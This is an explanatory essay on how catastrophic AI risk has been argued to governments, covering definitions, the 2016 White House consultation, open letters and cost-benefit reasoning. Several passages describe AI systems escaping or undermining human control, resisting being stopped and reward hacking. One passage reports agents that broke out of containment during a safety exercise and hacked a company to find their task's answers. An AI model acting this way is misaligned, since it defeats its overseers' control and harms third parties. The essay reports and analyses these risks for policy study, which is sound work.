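# Arguing long-term catastrophic AI risk to policymakers: how the case is made, what persuades, and how it sits beside present-day law

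## What is being argued, by whom and to whom?

Since about 2014, researchers, company heads and campaigners have told legislators, ministers, regulators and their staff that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could one day cause a catastrophe. They argue that AI systems may become able to cause harm on the scale of a society or the world, and that the research, institutions and laws that might prevent such harm take years to prepare. They conclude that governments should attend to the danger now, before it is close. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) write in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a survey for general readers, that anyone who waits for more advanced systems before acting may have waited too long.

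The argument includes no probability or date for a catastrophe. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can still accept it, as long as the possible harm is large and preparation takes a long time. It also leaves "attend to" undefined, and in practice the term has meant anything from funding research to banning a class of systems.

Speakers also differ on how AI would lead to disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish four routes: people who deliberately use AI to kill, for instance by designing a pathogen; companies or armies that deploy unsafe systems under pressure from rivals; accidents inside the organisations that build AI; and systems that escape human control. A policymaker who hears "AI catastrophe" may picture any of these, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. For example, tighter checks on laboratories that make DNA to order would hinder a bioterrorist but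 not an arms race.

### The main terms

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or the world, such as very many deaths. An existential risk is more extreme. The standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), is a risk that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential. On that definition, a disaster that people survive can still be existential, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

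Lawmakers define these risks differently. In December 2022, the US Congress wrote definitions of existential risk and global catastrophic risk into the U.S. Code. It confined existential risk to human extinction and defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. Its examples of such threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and accidents with emerging technologies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their day, sets a far lower bar. Under the archive copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed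 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

Two people at the same hearing can both say "catastrophic" when one means something like a bad industrial accident and the other means the end of civilisation. A legislator's vote for a bill about catastrophic risk is therefore weak evidence that they believe AI could cause human extinction.

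General AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. It is easy to confuse with general-purpose AI, the usual term for existing systems, such as chatbots, that can do many different jobs. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Politicians do not always distinguish general AI from superintelligence. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarised their proposed ban in September 2026, their definition of superintelligence included any system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. By that definition, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw general AI as well.

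Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it would require a system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or a power grid. They separately discuss a slower, "passive" version in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any system resisting. Experts disagree widely about the first kind, which some think is implausible and others think could end in human extinction.

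Present-day harms are those that AI already causes or is accused of causing: discrimination, fraud, lost privacy, injury. They have their own literature and often their own experts. The division also appears in official documents. The 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped all four from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, but kept fraud and non-consensual sexual imagery.

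### Two meanings of "long-term"

A long-term risk usually means one that people expect to arise years or decades from now. Speakers also use the phrase for a risk whose effects would last a very long time, and they switch between the two meanings, often without noticing. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, documented this confusion in the research literature. One author they examined defined "near-term" issues by when they arise and "long-term" issues by how advanced the AI is. They found that the two labels combine at least four separate matters: how capable the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are.

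A risk can be long-term in its effects without being far off. An algorithm in use today could entrench inequality for generations, and a superintelligence that arrived in three years and killed everyone would have permanent effects.

Bostrom's case for giving existential risk priority rests on how long its effects would last. He calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years, extinction would forfeit at least 10 quadrillion future lives, whether or not the disaster comes soon. Some of his critics argued about timing instead. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited surveys in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was imminent. As Prunkl and Whittlestone read the exchange, the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already. The AI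 researcher Andrew Ng came closer to that point when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody can work productively on a problem so remote, which is an objection to early action however large the stakes are.

### Who speaks and who listens

The best-known advocates are academics, above all Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that underlies modern AI. Heads of the leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have made the same case about their own products. Campaign groups such as ControlAI in Britain and the Future of Life Institute in the United States make it directly to politicians. Think tanks supply detail. Staff from the Carnegie Endowment and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for example,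 helped to write the 2026 international report.

The other side includes researchers who consider the danger remote or exaggerated, like Ng and Etzioni, and trade associations that fight particular bills. Other critics object that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already harming. The camps overlap. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, both prominent sceptics of predictions of AI catastrophe, worked on the international report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer.

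Most policymakers who hear these arguments are generalists. A British member of parliament typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems and have rarely had reason to study AI. Regulators and civil servants have more time for detail but less choice over what they work on. Some now have formal duties relating to AI catastrophe. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must set up a system for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents.

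Some policymakers also make the argument themselves. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Bernie Sanders and Casar used the campaigners' language to announce their bill, promising to stop companies "from building machines humans cannot control" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office.

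### The channels

At a public hearing, a committee invites witnesses of its choosing to read out a short statement and then answer questions on the record. A witness may get only a few minutes, but members can press the witness on weak points, and the testimony can influence legislation. California's legislators cited testimony from their own hearings among the reasons for SB 53.

A written submission to a committee can include more data and references than anyone could read aloud, though members are free to ignore it. A consultation response is narrower, because a ministry or agency publishes a proposal with questions and a deadline, and the replies bear on the wording of a particular rule. Organisations can also register a formal position on a bill. In its analysis of SB 53, a California State Assembly committee recorded that the technology trade association TechNet and other groups would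 oppose the bill unless its sponsors amended it. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have taken account of amendments from the week before, so such a list can be out of date when it is published.

Advocates also make their case in private briefings. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 45-minute meetings that García Martínez and colleagues at ControlAI held with members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. The politicians welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions", which few would risk in front of cameras. Such a briefing usually ends with the "ask", a specific request such as signing a public statement. No opponent is there to reply, and outsiders generally learn what happened only from the advocate.

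The 2026 international expert report, by contrast, makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues set out the disagreements and leave the choice to governments. This makes the report safe for a minister to quote, and Kyle drew on the 2025 edition in Munich. It also means that someone else has to recommend what governments should do.

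Open letters are short and leave out nearly all detail, so people who agree on little else can sign them. Politicians can then cite the signatories as authorities. For example, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a draft bill released in March by Bernie Sanders's Senate office, would halt the building of data centres. Its opening findings quote two open letters at length, alongside Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

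### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which advocates still bring to meetings. The statement's signatories declared in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI. So did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, along with Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not sign. In the release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said it was not too early to set up institutions, since the public had not been paying attention to pandemics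 before COVID-19 either. He said misinformation and malicious use were immediate risks that needed attention alongside the more distant risk of extinction.

Two months earlier, Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others had signed a letter demanding that laboratories stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The May sentence made no such specific demand. Its organisers wanted to open up discussion and make it widely known how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The wording suited that aim because it did not commit signatories to any probability, mechanism or law. An advocate can fairly cite it as evidence that eminent scientists and the heads of the leading companies take the risk of extinction seriously, but not that they support a given bill. It also doesn't show what share of AI researchers agree, because people chose whether to sign.

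Some people suspected the signatories' motives from the start. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and two years later parliamentarians were still telling García Martínez that company heads were hyping AI to attract investment. She answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely. She also opens with the statement and its list of names, because a campaigner who simply claims that AI could cause extinction is likely to be asked "How so?"

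In October 2025, a successor to the 2023 sentence added a demand. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* calls for superintelligence to be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people had signed.

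### From decades to years

Between 2012 and 2026, advocates described the danger as increasingly near. In 2012 Bostrom listed machine intelligence among technologies that people might develop "in the decades ahead", and a 2016 White House report filed general AI under long-term concerns. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues still described malicious use of AI as a threat for the coming decades, though they also considered near-future systems. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues were setting out scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI speeds up AI research. They judged that no system could yet work alone for long enough to escape control, but reported that the length of task AI agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That September Sanders and Casar could point to an incident, recounted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), in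 which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to their assignment.

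## How was the risk put to governments when it seemed decades away?

In 2016, Barack Obama's last full year as president, the White House asked researchers, companies and the public what the government should do about AI. Some people responded with warnings about an eventual catastrophe. They estimated that general AI was probably decades away, so they were asking officials to spend money and attention on a problem that their successors would face.

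The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, announced the effort on 3 May, and public workshops followed. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the report that came out of the process in October, lists five. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, counts four. The first workshop, in Seattle on 24 May, covered law and governance. The others covered social good in Washington, emerging topics in Palo Alto, safety and control at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 28 June, and social and economic effects in New York on 7 July. More than 2,000 people attended in person.

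At three of the five workshops, speakers kept returning to fairness. They often cited the risk scores that some American judges consulted in bail and sentencing hearings. ProPublica journalists had published evidence that one commercial tool for producing such scores was racially biased. A separate session in Pittsburgh covered safety, and much of the discussion was about engineering. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, argued that because AI algorithms were so opaque, the best protection was to list many bad outcomes and write specialised tests to rule them out.

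Several speakers also cited a new paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Its first author, Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, spoke in Pittsburgh. The paper explained its problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, the robot might disable its own vision. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket. An official could follow these examples without believing in superintelligence, and the Council reprinted the paper's list of problems in its report.

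OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published on 27 June, invited public comments until 22 July and warned that officials would not consider any longer than 2,000 words. Officials released the replies on 6 September in the White House's *Public input and next steps future artificial intelligence* (2016). The compilation, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), has 161 entries. Respondents included Boeing, a truck driver who expected to lose his or her job, and a citizen who asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*. There were fewer respondents than entries, because one respondent sent three comments and the submission from X, Google's former experimental laboratory, appears twice.

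### The request for research money

Nick Bostrom, who led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told OSTP on its behalf that AI might match or surpass human general intelligence in the coming decades, and that accidents with sufficiently advanced systems could pose serious risks to society. He listed famous people who shared the concern, such as Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, and then AI researchers, such as Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis. But he wrote that regulating AI because of these worries would be "extremely premature and undesirable", since existing systems were nowhere near powerful enough to threaten society on that scale.

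Bostrom asked the government to fund technical safety research and to consult groups that study long-range risks, including his own. He called four topics "shovel ready", meaning that work could start as soon as the money arrived. Scalable oversight means keeping a learning system on course when people can only rarely check its work. Interruptibility means removing a system's incentive to resist when people try to stop it. Work on reward hacking would prevent systems from meeting the letter of an objective through a destructive shortcut, and value learning would let them infer what people want even though people do not behave rationally. Each topic restates part of the fear of losing control as a computer science problem that a grant committee could assess. Bostrom also named researchers for officials to call.

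Andrew Critch of MIRI was more openly concerned with the distant future. He told OSTP that making sure a superhumanly intelligent machine behaved well mattered much more in the long run than accidents with self-driving cars. He cited surveys with median estimates between 2040 and 2050 for when such machines would be possible, and argued that work had to begin at once because a new research field takes so long to build.

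Critch also wanted the scientists who would eventually build general AI to learn a "security mindset". People who protect computer networks spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems, because they know an intelligent adversary will look for whatever they have missed. Machine learning researchers, by contrast, had made rapid progress by building something and seeing what happened. Critch thought that was fine for existing systems, but not for a machine that might find clever ways around its designers' constraints.

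Critch also advised against stirring up public fear, which he thought was not yet warranted and expected to backfire. Experts who suddenly face public criticism become defensive, he argued, and commit themselves to snap judgements such as "this problem is unimportant". He wanted researchers to work on the problem among themselves first, at conferences, so that they would have good answers ready when the public did have reason to worry. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement took nearly the opposite approach.

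Other submissions followed the same pattern. OpenAI, then a young non-profit, told OSTP that public funding could help researchers work on aligning AI with its users' values before anything serious went wrong. The Future of Life Institute asked that at least 5 percent of all AI funding go to safety, alignment and related work. The federal government was spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research, so its share would have been about $55 million.

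This was a modest request. It required no new law and threatened no company, and X, which was building self-driving cars and delivery drones, endorsed the research agenda in "Concrete Problems" as the right one. But the request had two weaknesses. Some of the people making it were likely to receive the money, although the same was true of nearly every academic who replied. And Bostrom called regulation premature without giving officials a way to tell when it no longer was.

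### The objections

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's largest scientific society, told OSTP that most AI researchers were sceptical about the superintelligence in Bostrom's recent book. Its committee said that successes at narrow tasks, such as DeepMind's at Go, had created a false impression that machines already had general intelligence. It offered no survey to support its claim about most researchers. By contrast, 80 percent of the AI researchers who answered the survey that the Council cited thought general AI would eventually come, and most thought it would then surpass people. However, Bostrom co-authored that survey, and researchers who expect superintelligence do not necessarily expect a catastrophe.

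The officers of the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, were more worried that exaggeration would harm science. They told OSTP that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. They wrote that inflated beliefs about AI lead people to use it where they should not, and that the resulting disappointment can cause a backlash against the whole field.

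Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, told OSTP that officials should not discuss the danger of a runaway AI as though it were known, because nobody could quantify it. He said doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". He feared that such talk would lead to reckless regulation, whereas the legal scholar Ryan Calo would soon complain that it drew attention away from existing problems. Hagemann wanted government to step in only when harm became a realistic prospect. People who think safety measures take decades to prepare would say that is too late.

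The US Chamber of Commerce's argument was weaker. Its technology centre told OSTP that fears of rogue AI are based on the assumption that machines can become sentient, with a will of their own. The advocates did not assume this in their submissions. The Future of Life Institute compared the danger to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. A machine can carry out a badly specified instruction without being conscious.

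Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo made a better objection to OSTP. They said that researchers call programs "autonomous" when they mean only that nobody can foresee every step, but the public takes the word to imply free will. A robot vacuum cleaner may take an unpredictable path, but it will not climb the walls, because its program and hardware rule that out. They added that people who imagine a machine takeover forget how many decisions humans would first have to make about what to fund, build and connect. That is a good reason to doubt that catastrophe is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about systems that learn, because a very capable program may be able to do far more than its makers realise.

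These critics disagreed with Bostrom about the future but often held similar views on research. The AAAI called safety research urgent and wanted funding for a discipline of AI safety engineering, and the Chamber supported basic research into safety and bias. Even Hagemann approvingly quoted the Future of Life Institute's view that the way to manage AI was to support safety research and not interfere with the technology's progress.

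### The White House's answer

The October report described the possibility of superintelligence, in which machines could design better machines in an accelerating series and leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It then explained why this possibility should have little effect on current policy.

The Council's technology committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. Attempts to build it by extending narrow systems had made little progress, and AI researchers had a record of over-optimism. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

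The committee held that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while funding some research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It thought superintelligence deserved some attention out of prudence, but "should not be the main driver of public policy".

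MIRI's staff called the result "very promising". They were pleased that the White House had acknowledged the debate at all and had recommended research into the challenges of longer-term capabilities. The AAAI and the Chamber also had reason to be content, because the Council reported a general consensus among commenters against broad regulation of AI. The submissions lean that way, but the commenters were self-selected, and a few wanted much tighter rules.

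### Would the same policies do in either case?

If the committee was right, officials did not have to decide how likely a catastrophe was, because even learning for certain in 2016 whether the fears were justified would hardly have changed what they should do next. This is a stronger claim than saying that some measures, often called no-regret measures, are worth taking even if the danger never arises. It also requires that there be no important measure worth taking only if the danger is real.

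**Research funding** supports the claim only in part. The sceptics wanted safety research too, but they would not have wanted all of it. Critch told OSTP that some problems with superintelligent systems will not show up in earlier ones. His example was a pair of AI systems that coordinate with or threaten each other without a communication channel, because each can simulate the other. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to pay for research on such problems.

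General spending on AI is even harder to square with the test. The Council recommended a steady increase in AI research and quoted Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, who said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Faster progress is a benefit if the fears are groundless, but if they are justified, the same money may bring the danger closer and leave less time for safety work. Research funding therefore passes the test only if officials separate safety research from the rest of the AI budget, but the Council set no share for safety.

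Security comes closest to what the committee had in mind. OpenAI told OSTP that an attacker could alter a photograph of a stop sign so that a machine read it as a different sign, while a person would notice no change. Fixing that is worthwhile whatever one believes about the future. Boeing wanted certain drones to carry a separate tamper-resistant device that would take over if the main system malfunctioned, citing a naval drone that strayed over Washington in 2010. It added that the same mechanism could later help control more advanced AI. Such a device does build some capacity to handle the distant risk, but a supervisor built to catch malfunctions may not control a system that can anticipate being stopped and has a reason to prevent it. Bostrom listed interruptibility as a separate problem for this reason.

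The case for **reporting to government** depends on whether companies have a choice. The Council asked industry to keep the government informed of its progress, including when it expected to reach important milestones towards general AI. Voluntary updates take little effort and are useful whether or not the danger is real, at least for economic planning. But the Council also noted that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive, and a laboratory close to a dangerous breakthrough would have the most reason to keep quiet. Forcing it to report would mean overriding trade secrets, which is much easier to justify if the danger is real. Rules on reporting accidents can be justified by their present-day safety benefits alone. The Council observed that airlines already shared data on incidents, while carmakers had no comparable system.

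Two submissions supported different kinds of **licensing**. Boeing told OSTP that an AI system should be licensed like a human driver, because tests can show what a learning system will probably do but can never prove that it will do nothing wrong. Such a licence makes sense for a car or an aircraft even if general AI never arrives. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan wanted the government to license the use of any computing system that posed a high enough risk. He compared this to restrictions on advanced weapons and expected industry to fight it "tooth and nail". Some of his examples were close to the present, such as a social network that shifts votes to raise its profits, but he also imagined a system that started a nuclear war. A licence to develop general-purpose AI, which nobody had yet built, would have had almost no benefit in 2016 unless one took distant dangers like this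 seriously.

**Limits on development** do not fit the claim at all. Stopping people from building more capable AI would sacrifice medical and economic gains for nothing if the fears are groundless, but it might be the most important policy of all if they are justified. The AAAI, though sceptical, told OSTP that government should consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, such as financial trading, where people cannot keep up with the machines. That would limit how people use AI, for a present-day reason. In the same submission, the AAAI rejected any curb on research because of "false perceptions of threat".

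The committee's claim was plausible in 2016 mainly because of the forecast that came before it. If general AI is decades away, people who fear it can agree with people who don't that licences and limits should wait, as Bostrom did, but they can no longer agree if it is five years away. The committee's view of policy therefore held only for people who accepted the timetable, although the committee presented it as holding whatever one believed about superintelligence. Anyone who repeats the argument today needs an up-to-date forecast.

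### "See it coming"

Obama gave the same answer more informally in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. As MIRI reported it, he said that general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he thought it prudent to watch for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. If general AI took three decades or five to arrive, he said, future generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out".

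This relies on people recognising the signs, and on enough time remaining once they do. Officials had asked researchers at the workshops and related meetings what the signs would be, and the Council recorded three kinds of answer. Some expected narrow systems to broaden gradually until, say, one robot could do all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person. Others looked for a single method that could handle problems that had previously needed several. A third group looked for specific technical breakthroughs, such as a program trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. Language models met the poetry example well before any robot could clean a house like a person, so a government watching for the robot would have missed the change.

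The Council also cited a review of fifty years of technology forecasts, which found that predictions more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. The Council used the poor record of AI forecasts to warn against excitement about general AI, but that record is an equally good reason to doubt its own assurance that general AI was at least decades away.

### Legislators take up the subject

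On 30 November 2016, three weeks after Donald Trump's election, Senator Ted Cruz chaired a subcommittee hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". It was billed as a broad overview of the field, including its effects on commerce. The witnesses were Andrew Moore, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. All four worked on building or applying AI, and none came from the institutes that had written to the White House about superintelligence.

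In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. Her draft also warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and, if people did not prepare, threaten humanity's control over its own creation and even the survival of the species. Parliament adopted the resolution in February 2017 but reduced this warning to a remark that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

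That remark appears in the recitals, the preamble in which legislators give their reasons. The working paragraphs deal with robots that injure people or damage property. Members asked the European Commission, which alone can propose EU laws, to consider whether victims should have to prove fault and whether compulsory insurance should cover the damage. They also asked it to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, with responsibility for the harm they cause. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups most worried about superintelligence, had already opposed that idea on ordinary legal grounds in its submission to OSTP, after Reuters reported on the draft. It argued that rights for AI would confuse who is accountable and displace the rights of real people.

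In Britain, a House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Clement-Jones reported in April 2018 that popular portrayals of AI were far removed from a more mundane reality. It considered general AI-specific regulation inappropriate at that stage, and asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to check whether existing liability rules were adequate for harm caused by AI systems. The distant risk is most visible in the last of five principles the committee proposed for a voluntary code, that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. The committee suggested that the code could become the basis for legislation if that ever proved necessary.

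## Why act before the danger is present?

Between 2016 and 2018, officials in Washington and legislators in London decided that most action on advanced AI could wait. People who disagree make at least five separate arguments, often combining them in a single speech. They argue that the possible loss is so large that even a small chance of it matters, that protection takes a long time to prepare, that some failures would leave nobody able to try again, that some precautions are worth taking whatever happens, and that a catastrophe could prevent future generations from ever living. These arguments support different policies, and a listener can reject any one of them and accept the others.

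### Small chances of enormous losses

Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that advanced AI will kill all 335 million Americans, and that a policy would cut this chance by a tenth, to 0.09 percent. The policy lowers each American's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. That saves 33,500 expected lives, the average number saved if the same gamble were repeated many times. At $10 million a life, the policy is worth $335 billion.

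Economists get figures like the $10 million from what people pay for products such as smoke alarms, or from how much extra pay they want for dangerous work, not from a judgement of what a person is worth. If 10,000 people would each give $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The question in the example is therefore whether an average American would pay $1,000 for the protection.

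The answer changes in proportion to the probability and to the policy's effect:

| Chance of the catastrophe | Value if the policy removes a tenth of the risk | Value if it removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $33.5 trillion | $3.35 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $3.35 trillion | $335 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $335 billion | $33.5 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $33.5 billion | $3.35 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $335 million | $33.5 million |

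People argue mostly about the probability, but a tenfold error in the policy's effect distorts the result just as much. The effect is usually the weaker assumption, because nobody has measured how much any law reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. A law could even increase it. If strict rules in one country drove development to a less careful one and raised the risk from 0.1 to 0.11 percent, the expected harm would be $335 billion.

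In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, including 10 percent for AI, they put the combined risk at 17 percent or more over the next century. If the risk is constant, it is about 1.85 percent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

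Shulman and Thornley then list precautions that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. These include prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total by 7 percent a year for ten years, which gives a benefit of $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, so the package would pay for itself even if the government counted only them.

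The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement, and Shulman and Thornley say they lack the room to defend it fully. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The package would still break even at about one in 1,600. They can also justify the pandemic spending without forecasting anything unprecedented, using the known cost and frequency of outbreaks like COVID-19, but they have no such argument for AI.

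However, AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. On the same assumptions, that money would only have to prevent a catastrophe in about one in 65,000 of the imagined worlds. This is a good case for a research budget, but not for government restrictions on what companies build, because the calculation leaves out what those restrictions would cost.

### Are the probabilities made up?

The Princeton sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor object to starting from a probability of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider how a forecaster might justify such a probability to someone who doubts it. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to losing control of a superintelligence. An astronomer can use a physical model that relates the size of asteroids to how often they hit the Earth,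 but nobody has such a model of technological progress and politics. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, and their estimates can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

Track records are not enough to decide which forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and a rival who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 percent. They calculate that under one standard scoring rule it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the rival was worse. A forecaster could therefore report a one-in-a-million risk as one in 100 without anyone being able to tell. That would raise the figure in the table above from $335 million to $3.35 trillion.

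Advocates can reply that a decision seldom requires an exact probability. It is often enough to work out how likely the catastrophe must be for a policy to be worth its cost. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 335 million people, a policy would cut that risk by a tenth, and each life saved is valued at $10 million. If the policy costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 33,500. If it costs $1 trillion, the chance must be above 1 in 335. Someone who cannot decide between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 can still approve the $10 billion policy, but cannot tell whether the $1 trillion policy is worthwhile.

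In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander also argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make an existential catastrophe more likely.

That is fair, but it does not make the two sides equal. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. In later work, summarised by the blogger Stephen Downes, Kapoor adds that extraordinary measures restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A company forbidden to publish its model can reasonably demand a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. But governments fund plenty of research based on hunches, so the objection, though strong against bans, is weak against modest spending.

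### Does a later death count for less?

Economists usually give a future benefit less weight than a present one, because people could invest the money in the meantime and prefer good things sooner. US agencies use annual discount rates between 2 and 7 percent. At 7 percent, the $335 billion policy is worth $239 billion if the catastrophe would come in 5 years, $11 billion if in 50, and less than $400 million if in 100.

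Many members of the public seem to discount even more steeply. Seth Baum's *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (2015) cites a study in which people discounted lives saved 20 years ahead by 25 percent a year. At that rate, one life saved today counts as much as 87 lives saved in 20 years.

Over long periods, discounting produces results that few people would accept. At 7 percent a year, the deaths of all 335 million Americans in 300 years would matter less than a single death today. This is a reason not to apply an investor's rate to lives in the distant future, but it does not show which rate is right. The dispute matters less for AI now than in 2016, because advocates have moved their forecasts from decades to years. Harm expected in five years keeps most of its weight at any discount rate a US agency uses.

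### People who do not exist yet

Longtermists are particularly concerned that humanity's distant future should go well. Many of them think extinction would be so bad mainly because of all the people who would then never be born. Using Bostrom's minimum of 10 quadrillion future lives, a policy that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million lives in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives would be worth $100 trillion, roughly three times what the US economy produces in a year.

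With numbers like these, tiny chances outweigh every other concern. A precaution with a one-in-a-billion chance of mattering would take priority over a cancer treatment programme, although nobody can distinguish such a chance from zero. Shulman and Thornley object that the argument "overshoots". A government that followed it would have reason to adopt policies that voters would not tolerate for long, such as raising taxes, cutting Social Security and medical care, and perhaps building underground colonies whose residents would be permanently isolated in case they had to restart civilisation.

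Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermists should ask governments to fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and should not press for more even in private. They hold this partly out of respect for other citizens. They also expect that if longtermists pressed for more, people would worry about them using the state to impose sacrifices on the living, and would exclude them. They think an ordinary cost-benefit test justifies far more spending than governments now undertake.

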